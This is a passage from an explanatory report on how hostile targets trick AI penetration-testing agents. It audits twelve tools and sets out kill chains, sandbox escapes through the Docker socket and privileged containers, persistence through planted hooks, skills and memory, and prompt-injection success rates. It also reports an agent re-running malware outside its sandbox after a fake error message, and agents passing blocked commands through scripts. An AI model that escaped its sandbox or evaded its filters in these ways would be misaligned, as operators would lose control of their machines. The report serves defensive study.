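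The least disruptive defence in Shah's test was to tell agents that can make repairs not to make any. The agent still sees all the evidence and gives up only the repairs. With this instruction, seven of the eight models copied the attacker's command in less than 2% of trials, and none of the eight issued a dangerous command on the harmless records. Llama still copied the attacker's command in 30% of trials. Shah therefore also recommends restricting the agent's tools, since an agent that can only read logs can't run a planted command.

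## How does an attacker get from the agent's workspace to the operator's machine?

An attacker who gets a security agent to run a harmful program usually gains access to the worker first. This access is of little use if the worker is well isolated and holds no keys. To find out how many real tools are built this way, Pasquini and colleagues used agent-phishing to reach the worker, then looked for routes from there to the operator's machine.

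### The twelve tools

They chose the most popular open-source agents for "black-box" testing, in which the tester starts without inside knowledge of the target, and left out tools that only review source code. The chosen agents still varied widely in popularity. In June 2026, STRIX had almost 26,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where developers use stars to bookmark projects, while DarkMoon had 379.

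Nine of the tools can run the worker in Docker, a program for managing containers, though this is optional in CAI, Artemis and PentestAgent. METATRON, nebula and xalgorix have no sandbox. Following their threat model, the researchers turned on every optional protection and assumed a careful operator, so a hastily installed copy could be easier to attack than the results below suggest.

| Tool | GitHub stars | Container | Secrets within reach | Persistence | Access to the host |
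|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIX | 25,951 | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| PentAGI | 17,668 | Yes | All | Hard | Full |
| PentestGPT | 13,661 | Yes | Model keys | Hard | Full |
| CAI | 9,085 | Optional | All | Hard | Full |
| METATRON | 3,054 | No | All | Hard | Full |
| PentestAgent | 2,636 | Optional | All | Hard | Full |
| RedAmon | 1,979 | Yes | Model keys and more | Hard | Network only |
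| nebula | 973 | No | All | Hard | Full |
| AIRecon | 643 | Yes | All | Hard | Full |
| xalgorix | 603 | No | All | Hard | Full |
| Artemis | 519 | Optional | Model keys | Soft | None found |
| DarkMoon | 379 | Yes | All | Hard | Full |

"Model keys" are the API keys for the language model, and "all" means every secret on the host. The last column follows the paper's main table. The table's entry for PentestGPT is doubtful, for reasons given below. The researchers concluded that an attacker could run code on the worker in all twelve tools and use it against anyone, whatever guardrails the tool had.

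### Five stages

Security researchers call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. Pasquini and colleagues found the same weaknesses in so many tools that they drew up one chain for all of them:

1. The agent runs the attacker's program on the worker.
2. The attacker moves to the orchestrator, which holds the keys and the agent's memory.
3. The attacker achieves persistence by changing something that will still be there after the operator wipes the worker.
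4. The attacker escapes from the sandbox.
5. The attacker runs programs on the host and can continue like any other intruder.

Few attacks need every stage. In the three tools without a sandbox, the attacker's first program already runs on the host. Other tools run the worker and the orchestrator in a single container, with no boundary between them. In DarkMoon, an attacker can go straight from the worker to the host.

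### Writable shared folders

The orchestrator and the worker have to exchange files, such as the final report. The easiest way is to give both write access to one folder. This becomes dangerous if the folder also contains programs or settings that the orchestrator loads and trusts, because an attacker on the worker can change what the orchestrator does without finding a flaw in it.

PentestGPT uses Claude Code as its orchestrator and runs it in a container. To save the operator from logging in again after every restart, it keeps Claude Code's settings in storage that outlasts the container. The account that runs the agent's commands owns this storage, so the attacker's program can edit the settings. These settings can include "hooks", commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. The attacker adds one that runs before the agent's first action in every session. Claude Code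 runs the hook without input from the model, so the model's ability to recognise an attack doesn't prevent it.

The same fault does more damage in PentestAgent, because its orchestrator runs directly on the host. The container and the host share a settings folder, and one file in it lists helper programs for the orchestrator to start. An attacker can add a program to that list without breaking the container's isolation. When the operator next opens PentestAgent, the host runs the program under the operator's account and passes it the operator's API keys.

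### Internal services that trust every caller

According to RedAmon's README, every component runs inside Docker and communicates through "well-defined APIs". The basic installation has six containers, including a Kali Linux worker, the agent, a web application and a "recon orchestrator" that starts extra containers for scanning jobs. This design looks better than PentestGPT's because the worker and the agent are in separate containers.

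The worker and the recon orchestrator share an internal network, and the recon orchestrator accepts requests without authentication. Its only restriction is on which websites may contact it through a visitor's browser. Browsers enforce that restriction, so it has no effect on a program running on the worker.

The recon orchestrator can also send commands to Docker on the host. It accepts settings from an address that the caller supplies, including which software package to run in the new container. An attacker can therefore make it start a container of their choice, connected to the host's network. From there, they can reach services that the host offers only to its own programs. These services are often poorly protected because nobody expects an outsider to reach them. Pasquini and colleagues count this as a partial escape because they got onto the host's network but didn't run a program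 on the host itself.

### Tools that run on the host

AIRecon runs its worker in a container and its orchestrator on the host. The container shares the host's network, and the orchestrator's control interface requires no login, so a program on the worker can impersonate the operator and send messages to the agent.

A second fault lets the attacker exploit this. One of the agent's tools correctly runs commands in the container, but another runs Python code inside the orchestrator and therefore on the host. The attacker sends a chat message asking the model to use the second tool, and the model does so. The software delivers this message as a user's, so AIRecon's model isn't making the mistake seen in the role-confusion experiments, where models took a tool's output for a user's words. Training a model to obey users and distrust tool output therefore can't help here.

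CAI has had a more direct version of this problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in a function that lets CAI's agents log in to remote machines. The function neutralised special characters in the password and the command, but not in the username, host name or port. *Cybersecurity AI agent is Vulnerable to Command Injection (CVE-2025-67511)*, from the security company Checkmarx, explains that an attacker could run commands on the machine running the agent by putting a malicious host name in material the agent reads. INCIBE's record rates the flaw critical, at 9.6 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25130* (2026) lists several similar flaws in other CAI tools, including one for finding files.

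These flaws resemble the one in Cobalt Strike that let an attacker take over the red team's console by sending a malformed username from a captured machine. They also let an attacker bypass the worker. The faulty tool runs on the operator's side, so the target only has to supply a name, and the agent never has to download or run a program.

### Why testers loosen their containers

Penetration testers depend on network scanners such as Nmap, which can identify a machine's operating system by sending it specially crafted packets and examining the replies. This requires low-level network access that operating systems normally reserve for administrators, so developers give the container extra permissions and run the agent's commands with administrator rights inside it. Pasquini and colleagues found administrator rights in every worker they tested. An attacker who takes over a worker immediately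 gets the same rights and can switch off any protection that runs inside the container.

Each extra permission also lets programs in the container use more of the kernel it shares with the host, which gives them more chances to exploit a kernel flaw and escape to the host. The paper cites CVE-2022-0185, a Linux kernel flaw, as an example.

But none of the escapes that the researchers describe needed a kernel flaw. They relied on privileges or connections well beyond what a scanner requires:

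- AIRecon, CAI and DarkMoon put a container directly on the host's network instead of giving it a separate one.
- CAI and PentestAgent use Docker's "privileged" mode, which turns off most of a container's restrictions. In CAI this gave the researchers four separate ways out, and each took a single command.
- DarkMoon and PentAGI give a container control of Docker itself.

STRIX's container has two of the permissions that scanning tools use, one for sending raw packets and one for changing network settings, and the researchers found no reliable way out of it. Scanning seems to require a somewhat weaker container, but most of these tools weakened theirs much further, often for convenience.

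### Control of the container manager

Docker's background service has full administrator rights on the host and receives commands through a local channel called a socket. Any program that can use the socket can use it to start a new container with the host's entire disk attached, then read or change anything on that disk. This works even if the program is running in a container that is otherwise perfectly isolated.

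DarkMoon connects the socket to the container where the agent runs all its commands. PentAGI connects it to the agent's main container, and its sample settings file turns this on, so anyone who follows the quick-start guide gets the weakness without choosing it. The paper's list of privileges shows PentAGI's socket only in the orchestrator's container, but the paper describes the escape as going directly from the agent's container to the host. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker would need an extra step, but the operator would lose control of the host either way.

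PentAGI has a reason to send commands to Docker, since it picks a suitable container for each task. vxcontrol's *PentAGI*, the project's README, promises that all operations run with "complete isolation". It also warns that giving a user account control of Docker grants that account "root-equivalent privileges", meaning those of an administrator. The warning is about people installing the software, but it applies equally to a program in a container with the same access.

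*Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, an earlier slide presentation by Pasquini and Bazyli that covered ten tools, shows the whole chain on PentAGI. The agent found a decoding program on the target and downloaded it. It checked the file type, listed the function names, looked through the disassembled code and ran the program. The program opened a connection back to the attacker, who then used the socket to take over the host. Most of the attacker's work went into making the program look harmless, and taking over the host was easy by comparison.

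PentAGI's *Distributed setup* describes a safer arrangement that runs the workers on a second server. An attacker who takes over Docker there would not automatically control the main machine. The developers recommend this arrangement for production and security-sensitive use, but they call it an advanced setup, and the standard installation doesn't include it.

### An agent that leaves the sandbox by itself

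A sandbox can also fail without any technical fault if the agent can decide when to use it. Claude Code runs on the user's machine and can put individual commands in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network. Pasquini and Bazyli gave it a harmful program that tried to contact an outside server. The sandbox blocked the connection, and the error message named the server. The agent recognised the program as malware and refused to run it.

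They then altered the program to check whether it was in a sandbox. If it was, the program did nothing harmful and printed a false error message about the sandbox blocking a file it needed. The agent accepted the explanation and ran the program again outside the sandbox, where it opened a connection to the attacker.

The slides give no success rate, so this shows only that the trick can work. In Baldur's trick on ARTEX, false error messages also led an agent to run a script. Error messages are hard for agents to judge because sandboxes do break legitimate programs, and coding agents spend much of their time working around such problems.

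### Staying after the worker is gone

If the operator wipes the worker after each job, the attacker can keep access only by changing something that survives the wipe. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In hard persistence, the attacker changes the tool's code or configuration, or plants a program on the orchestrator or the host. In soft persistence, the attacker plants text in the agent's memory or skills. Altered code runs every time the tool loads it, whereas planted text works only if the model reads it and follows it.

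RedAmon is open to both. Its worker can write to a folder on the host that contains the source code of the agent's tools. If an attacker adds code there, wiping the worker doesn't remove it, because the folder isn't part of the container. The next worker loads the altered code as it starts, so the attacker regains access before the agent has done anything. RedAmon's developers tell contributors that they only need to restart the worker after editing these files, so the arrangement is for contributors' convenience. The altered code runs only on the worker, so it doesn't give the attacker control of the host.

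For soft persistence, the researchers used RedAmon's skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of task. The worker holds a key that RedAmon's internal services accept, and an attacker can use it to save a new skill in any user's account. RedAmon switches the skill on by default and adds its short description to the prompt used to sort each of that user's requests. If the sorting step selects the skill, up to 50 kilobytes of the attacker's text go into the agent's standing instructions. The attacker can use that text to instruct the agent to download and run the attacker's program again. The skill is stored in a database, so it survives restarts and complete rebuilds of the containers.

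The researchers don't say how often a model would follow such a skill. Newer models ignore many instructions planted in web pages, but a skill is part of the model's standing instructions, which normally come from the operator, so the model probably has much less reason to distrust it. How often the model follows the skill hardly matters for RedAmon, because the attacker can change the code instead, but it matters more for Artemis, where the researchers achieved only soft persistence.

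Soft persistence may also be harder to remove, because an operator can compare a tool's code with the published version but has no correct version of an agent's memory to compare with. PentAGI, for instance, stores "successful approaches for future use", according to its README. A false lesson saved during one client's test could come up again during another's. Pasquini and colleagues know of no automatic check that reliably detects this. Having a person approve every new memory may also be impractical, because agents save them so often.

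### Stolen secrets and attacks on others

An attacker can steal secrets without reaching the host. The researchers could access secrets in eleven of the twelve tools, all except STRIX. The worker, which handles hostile files, doesn't need any of these secrets for its job. In many tools it can read them only because it shares a container with the orchestrator.

RedAmon keeps them in separate containers but gives both the same internal key. Its web application accepts that key for every kind of request and doesn't check whose data the caller is asking for. An attacker who takes over the worker during one user's job can therefore copy every user's past conversations and stored credentials, and can return later to copy new ones. According to the README, the credentials can include keys for several model providers and for more than a dozen search and threat-intelligence services. If a consultancy's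 staff share one installation, one hostile target could expose their work for every client.

The attacker's other lesser gain is the ability to use the operator's machine against somebody else. Seven of the twelve tools have guardrails that should limit this, such as blocking destructive commands or keeping the agent away from forbidden targets. When the user creates a job, RedAmon checks the target against a list of about 150 protected domains, including government and financial websites. A second language model later reviews the commands the agent proposes.

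These checks cover only what the model proposes, and nothing checks what the worker then does. Once the attacker's own program is running, its commands never reach the guardrail because they don't come from the model. The researchers also found that an agent could often get the model's own blocked commands past the filters by saving them in a script and running it.

Operators are unlikely to notice the attacker, because the activity doesn't appear in the tool's interface. The researchers write that the only reliable way to find it is to read the worker container's raw system logs, which isn't part of normal use. Operators could first learn of it when the owner of a system they have never heard of complains.

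### Did they take over eight hosts or nine?

Pasquini and colleagues write that they escaped to the host in some form in ten of the twelve tools and took full control of it in eight. But their main table lists full control for nine tools and network access only for RedAmon.

PentestGPT probably accounts for the difference. The main table lists it as a full host takeover, but the appendix that explains each escape leaves it out. That appendix describes five full escapes (CAI, AIRecon, DarkMoon, PentAGI and PentestAgent), and adding the three tools without a sandbox gives eight. The paper's account of PentestGPT also ends with the attacker controlling Claude Code, which runs inside the container. And the table lists only model keys as the secrets an attacker can reach through PentestGPT, although the paper's stated rule is to mark a tool "all" when the attacker controls the host.

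Eight is therefore the better-supported figure for full control. The count of ten for any kind of escape is higher than the paper's evidence supports, because it includes PentestGPT, and the paper describes no route from that tool's container to the host. The paper documents nine cases, which are the eight full takeovers and a partial escape from RedAmon. Three of the eight tools that were fully taken over had no sandbox, so the paper documents five full escapes and one partial escape among the nine sandboxed tools.

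The researchers found no reliable escape from STRIX or Artemis. They could still reach the model keys in Artemis and plant text that might outlast the session. They could do neither in STRIX, but they could run code on the worker and use it to attack others. They also found that STRIX, like CAI, marks the start and end of a tool's output with ordinary text, so a program on the worker can fake the end marker and pass off what follows as the user's words. This gives an attacker more influence over the model but doesn't by itself let them run code on the orchestrator.

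Another team might still find an escape from STRIX or Artemis, since a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. But STRIX is by far the most popular of the twelve tools, and the two together have about a third of all the stars. Although stars are at best a rough guide to use, "ten of twelve tools" probably overstates the share of users who were exposed.

### Have the developers fixed the flaws?

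Pasquini and colleagues report no replies or fixes from the developers. They examined only one version of each tool, so current versions may no longer have some of the faults.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) describes a sandbox flaw, published on 6 July, in the part of PentAGI that communicates with Docker. As of 17 November, the record listed no known attacks and no repaired version, although someone had proposed a fix. The researchers exploited the same part of PentAGI, but the record doesn't mention the audit, so this may be a separate discovery. The severity score of 5.3 out of 10 assumes that the flaw affects only PentAGI, so the score is too low if this is the flaw the researchers used to take over the host.

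OffSeq's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026) covers a second sandbox flaw, in the file that contains the testing agent's instructions. The record describes it as difficult to exploit, but a working example is public. The developers did not respond to an early report of the flaw, and the record listed no fix on 1 November.

When the flaw in CAI's login function became public in December 2025, INCIBE recorded no fix. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025) links to a change in CAI's code, so CAI's developers may have fixed the flaw since. A fix wouldn't affect the escapes in the 2026 audit, which depend on the privileges that CAI gives its container.

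## How often do operators meet targets that fight back?

Nobody knows how often this happens. The research and news coverage of these attacks contains no confirmed case of an authorised tester losing control of a machine because a target tricked the tester's agent. All the documented takeovers of testing agents come from experiments. The closest case outside experiments is Tenet Security's claim that error reports it planted got agents to run code inside large, unnamed companies, but those agents were programmers' coding agents, not testing agents.

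The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that operators are safe. Agent-phishing became public in June 2026, so attackers have had little time to copy it. An operator may also never notice an attack, because an intruder's commands on the worker don't appear in the tool's interface. A security firm would have little reason to announce that a client's server had taken over its machine. In malware analysis, attackers have already started trying to fool AI agents, as the fake system messages in macOS.Gaslight show.

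There is better evidence of operators exposing their own data. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes a search by the security company NorForge for control panels of Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates AI agents and that many people use for hacking. Many of the panels were open to anyone, and they listed targets, the weaknesses found there, passwords and API keys. More than 20 looked malicious, but a considerable number seemed to belong to legitimate red teams, whose clients' test results were on the open web.

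### What honeypots have recorded

Honeypots on the open internet record the reverse case, where an AI agent attacks a decoy. These records give a rough idea of how many such agents are active, and therefore how much reason server owners have to set traps for them.

In 2024, Reworr and Volkov built a honeypot that used planted text and the timing of replies to identify AI agents. Its public tally, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has passed 16.6 million interactions from visitors of all kinds. *AI Hackers in the Wild*, an undated blog post by the security vendor Dropzone AI, reports only two confirmed AI agents in 12.4 million honeypot interactions.

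Counts like this probably understate the number of agents today, because a honeypot that relies on planted instructions detects only agents that obey them, and current models rarely do. In *Say Shibboleth*, a November 2026 paper on identifying the model and software behind an attack, Pasquini and colleagues hid a request for the agent's name in a decoy service. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its real name. The agents replied 27 times, but with empty messages, placeholders or a false name that the request had suggested. All of them recognised the text as a prompt injection.

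The researchers' own method requires an agent to reveal information about itself to gain access. One decoy offers deployment keys through MCP, a standard protocol for connecting agents to tools. To open a session, the agent must state which model it runs, and the decoy rejects placeholders and the names of retired models. The agent must then write several short texts, such as a log entry and a rollback note, to get the keys. A classifier compares short letter sequences in these texts with samples from known models. In a direct comparison with the planted request, this decoy got the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs.

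Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop. For example, it holds a request open for 150 seconds and records when the harness times out. It also leaks passwords in several formats, because some harnesses mask passwords in certain formats before they reach the model.

In the laboratory, agents' stated names and writing style together identified the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of runs on two decoys. Most of that accuracy came from the names, and writing style alone identified the right model in about half the runs. The harness decoy identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

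An attacker can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. In runs with six models, this instruction cut the accuracy of stated names from 95% to 8%. The classifier still recognised the model from its writing in 77% of these runs, compared with 81% without the instruction.

A small deployment of decoys on the internet has recorded real attack attempts, including one from DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness the researchers hadn't considered when designing the decoys. The researchers describe such findings as sparse and don't say how many attempts there were, so the deployment can't yet show how common AI attackers are.

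These decoys would work equally well on an authorised tester's agent. A hostile server could identify the visiting agent's model and harness, then serve a trap its owner had already tested on that combination.

### Tools that strike back

Along with their audit of testing tools, Pasquini and colleagues released BlackSea, an open-source defence against AI-driven attacks that anyone can install. It uses agent-phishing, putting booby-trapped files on the machine it protects. If an attacking agent runs one, the defender can run code on the agent's own machine and collect information about the attacker. The researchers report no results from using BlackSea against real intruders.

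*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a decoy page designed to get an agent to hand over its API key. The page sits next to a web application with a real flaw. Ordinary users have no reason to visit it, but an agent exploring the site will find it. A language model writes the page's replies to fit what the agent has tried so far. When the agent shows sustained interest, the page displays a message that privileged access requires an API key. The agent may then look for one in its own environment and send it.

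Eight testing agents attacked this application, each running three times on each of two models. AgentTrap captured a key in nine of the 48 runs (18.8%), all among the twelve runs by CAI and PentestAgent. STRIX could not have leaked the key, because its tools run in a sandbox that can't reach it. In three other tools, the models recognised an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Those three ran on Claude models, whereas CAI and PentestAgent ran on DeepSeek models, so the test doesn't show whether a Claude model would have protected the key in CAI.

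### Decoys that delay, divert or detect

AgentTrap was also only modestly successful at its other aim, drawing agents away from the real flaw. Agents broke into the real application in 46 of 48 runs without the decoy and in 38 with it. Six of the eight prevented break-ins were again in CAI and PentestAgent.

CHeaT, an open-source tool by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, automatically adds decoys to a network. Its 15 techniques include hiding assets from the agent and planting false credentials. The researchers also got an agent to run untrusted code, which might give the defender access to the attacker's machine. A tool known for delaying agents could therefore do more serious harm to an operator.

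*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that diverts attackers to an isolated copy of the application and never touches their machines. Before any attack, an AI defender reads the application's source code and plans fake pages and credentials, without knowing which flaw an attacker might use. The defence treats a visitor as a confirmed attacker if they open a fake page, use a fake credential, or send an obvious attack to a part of the site that the plan marks as risky. It then sends all of that visitor's later requests to the copy.

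The researchers tested this on 40 web applications with critical flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of the real applications without the decoys and five with them. For ARTEX, an open-source agent that criminals have used, the number fell from 20 to none, although only 31 of its 40 runs against the decoys were valid. On 20 new applications, it fell from 15 to none. In about half of ARTEX's runs against decoys, its attack worked only on the copy, not the real application.

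These figures may overstate how well the defence works. Each agent attacked each application only once per configuration, and the test set-up identified for the router which requests came from the attacker. On the open internet, an intruder who switched to a new address would count as a new visitor.

An authorised tester who encountered this system could get a partly false report. ARTEX recorded a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks with decoys, and in 20 of those cases none of its attacks had worked.

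### Do decoys add anything to ordinary hardening?

Most studies compare decoys with no defence at all, so they can't show whether fixing the system would have worked as well. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared decoys with fixing the system. The target was a mock records service whose debugging page leaked a real access key, and the attacker was a small model with four billion parameters. Each of the three conditions had 20 sessions.

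| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Replaced with a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak. The decoy key added detection, because anyone who used it identified themselves and lost access for 15 minutes. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi had left the leak open and put decoys elsewhere on the site. The agent in that trial, a somewhat larger model, took the real key and never looked at the decoys. Each type of decoy was tested in only one session, but the result makes sense, since an agent that already has a way in has no reason to explore.

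This result is consistent with the one from Roh and colleagues. Ghifiardi's defender knew about the leak and could remove it, leaving nothing for a decoy to prevent. Roh's defender didn't know where the flaw was, so couldn't fix it. Decoys probably help prevent break-ins mainly while a system still has unknown flaws, and mainly if they trigger a stronger response, such as moving the attacker to a copy.

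Another of Ghifiardi's trials suggests that legitimate agents also touch decoys. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched the debugging page, chose the key that seemed to have leaked, and lost its access. A 15-minute suspension does little harm, but if the bait had been a BlackSea file, the defender would have taken over a legitimate user's machine.

### Agents that know what a honeypot looks like

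Attackers can respond by teaching their agents to recognise decoys (honeypots). In the *Rouxii* experiments, explaining the known signs of a decoy to agents raised the share they identified from 19% to 97%. Cordeiro and colleagues found the largest gain for decoys that imitate industrial equipment, where the rate rose from 11% to 97%.

The researchers then looked for ways to attack the honeypots themselves. One malformed message froze Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers, though its network ports still appeared open. Another overwrote the station name that GasPot, an imitation of a fuel-tank monitor, shows to later visitors. An authorised tester would need to keep an agent from doing this, because a honeypot may belong to somebody outside the agreed scope.

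Recognising decoys also saves money. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, have an agent score each machine before attacking it:

r = bV − (1 − b)P

Here b measures how genuine the machine seems, from 0 to 1, V is the severity of its known flaw, and P is the typical loss from wasting effort on a honeypot. The agent subtracts a penalty for what it has already spent on each machine, then attacks the machine with the highest score. The researchers tested this method on 12 real machines and eight honeypots, and report that it helped the agent use its budget effectively.

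The formula counts only wasted effort, not damage to the agent's own machine, because Xie and colleagues assume that defenders never hack back. Their most thorough check runs commands on the suspect machine and tests whether it can send data out, but only after the agent has broken in. By then, an agent could already have downloaded and run a harmful file.

Knowing the signs of honeypots also doesn't help against BlackSea, because it can put its files on an ordinary server. An agent that suspects a trap may still keep attacking. In the *Say Shibboleth* comparison, 12 of 21 agents that saw a planted request called the server a honeypot or trap but kept attacking it. They told their operator about their suspicion, and an operator who had been watching could have stopped them.

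### What different hostile shares would mean

A simple calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of targets. Let h be the share of targets that carry a working trap, s the chance that the trap succeeds against a visiting agent, and n the number of targets. If the targets are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is:

P = 1 − (1 − hs)ⁿ

If one target in 1,000 is hostile and traps succeed 97.8% of the time, as in the agent-phishing experiment, an agent that tests 500 targets has about a 39% chance of being compromised at least once. If one target in 10,000 is hostile, the chance is about 5%. Both hostile shares are assumptions, because nobody has measured the actual share.

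| Assumed hostile share | 100 targets | 500 targets | 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.3% | 38.7% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 38.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

The result depends only on the product of h and s, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. The laboratory value of s is probably too high for most real targets, where the bait would be harder to find. If a trap succeeded only one time in ten, the 39% figure would fall to about 5%.

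"Compromise" here means only that the attacker runs code on the worker, which may or may not give them access to the host. Targets may not be independent, because one company could install the same trap on hundreds of servers, so that an operator meets either none or many.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite a census of about 150,000 industrial control systems that appeared to be exposed on the internet, in which roughly one in five was a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. Decoys are evidently common in some parts of the internet, but surveys of honeypots don't show how often targets fight back. Most honeypots only watch and record, so the share that would attack a visitor could be far smaller.

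Risk also builds up across an industry. If one in 10,000 targets is hostile, a freelancer who tests 20 sites a year can reasonably ignore the risk, but a company that runs its agent against thousands of targets can't, and neither can the developer of a tool that many such companies use.

### The dispute over striking back

Server owners have good reasons to want such traps. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used Cairn to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins, in about two weeks. The agents did nearly all the work. Snorre links 14 of the open panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects between them, to one Chinese-speaking group. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers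 using Cairn gained access or data at ten of at least 19 organisations. These counts differ too much to describe the same set of victims, but in each case criminals used a tool that legitimate testers also use.

A defender under this sort of attack may have little time. Roh and colleagues cite ARTEX intrusions that gained privileged access within hours. A trap that gave the defender access to the attacker's machine could reveal who ran the campaign, which other companies were on the target list and where the stolen data was. Attackers' machines are not always hard to get into, since one Cairn panel displayed the administrator login for the attacker's data store.

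A trap can't distinguish a criminal from an authorised tester. Both send an agent that looks for weaknesses and breaks in where it can, and both may use the same software, as the Cairn panels show. Fingerprinting can identify the model and the harness, but not whether the visitor has permission. A company can recognise its own red team's addresses, but it doesn't know in advance who will arrive through a bug bounty programme. Some programmes ask testers to label their traffic, but a criminal could copy the label.

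Criminal intruders often work through computers they have hijacked, so a counter-attack can hit an earlier victim. *Say Shibboleth* treats Mantis's counter-attack and BlackSea as forms of hack-back and therefore not generally applicable, although its lead author, Dario Pasquini, also led the work on both.

*Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) proposes a middle course, which is to leave traceable material for thieves to take, such as files that signal their location and fake credentials that reveal who uses them. But its list of "passive" techniques also includes payloads designed for particular environments and traps in the software supply chain, which would presumably run on somebody else's computer. It is clearer to distinguish techniques by where they take effect. Suspending a visitor's access or sending the visitor to a copy changes only the defender's own systems,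 while a BlackSea file runs on the visitor's.

### The law and bug bounty rules

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation, or to intentionally damage someone else's computer by sending it code. The Act exempts authorised law enforcement and intelligence work but has no exception for private victims who strike back. Members of Congress proposed one in the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither bill became law.

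A defender's argument that the agent chose to download and run the file seems weak, because a person who runs a disguised program hasn't agreed to what it secretly does. The same argument would excuse anyone who spreads malware under a false name. The defender's best argument would be that the agent was trespassing, but this would fail against an authorised tester's agent.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a trap set for any visitor could still be an offence. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. This Act, too, gives private victims no right to hack back. Operators and targets are often in different countries, so a defender may have to comply with both countries' laws.

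Decoys that only delay or detect are much safer legally, because they run on the owner's systems. A key captured by AgentTrap falls somewhere in between. The agent itself sends the key, but a defender who used it to log in to the operator's account would again risk committing unauthorised access.

Bug bounty rules mostly restrict the tester. They typically list the systems in scope, forbid methods such as overloading a service, and require testers to stop if they reach other people's data. In return, many programmes offer a "safe harbour". Under HackerOne's standard wording, the company treats good-faith research as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. The wording doesn't cover technical harm that a target might do to the tester. Still, a company that ran BlackSea on a system in scope would be breaking into the computers of people it had invited to attack that system.

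The safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. An agent that follows a link to a supplier's server may leave the agreed scope without its operator noticing. The supplier has made no such promise and may have good reason to treat the agent as an intruder.

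## Can better models, filters or human approval stop these attacks?

An operator can't tell in advance which targets will attack its agent, so its defences have to work against all of them. The most common defences are meant to keep the agent from taking a harmful step. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, add filters that look for attacks, and have a person or a second AI system approve commands before they run. These measures stop many attacks, but they do much less against a target that offers the agent a program that looks useful.

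### How well do models resist planted instructions?

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, cites an older benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which these attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5, from July 2026, failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In its system card for Opus 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic describes prompt injection as the part of agent safety that improved most.

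Coding agents, like many security agents, have a command line. Digital Applied (2026) cites results for coding agents from the system card for Fable 5, released in June. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded 0.41% of the time on Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time on Opus 4.8.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. A hostile target has to use the second route. The companies run different tests, so these figures can't show whose models are safer.

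Newer models may do better still. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's September system card, reports a further improvement against indirect injection. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 has a relative weakness in accepting claims of authorisation it can't verify. That finding comes from a general behaviour test, but a hostile server can make such claims too. Anthropic's latest top model, Fable 5.2, dates from November, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

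### One attempt and many

A low success rate per attempt protects an operator only if the attacker can't keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In one setting without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, at least one of ten attempts should then succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. So the attempts weren't independent, probably because attacks on the model succeed easily in some situations and very rarely in others. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded.

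Fixed tests can also miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker finds quickly. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether an attacker could get an email assistant to send a reply when its user had asked only for things like a summary. Ordinary emails that falsely claimed permission worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 write the emails, while a judge model explained each failure. This attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three parallel attempts, and it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

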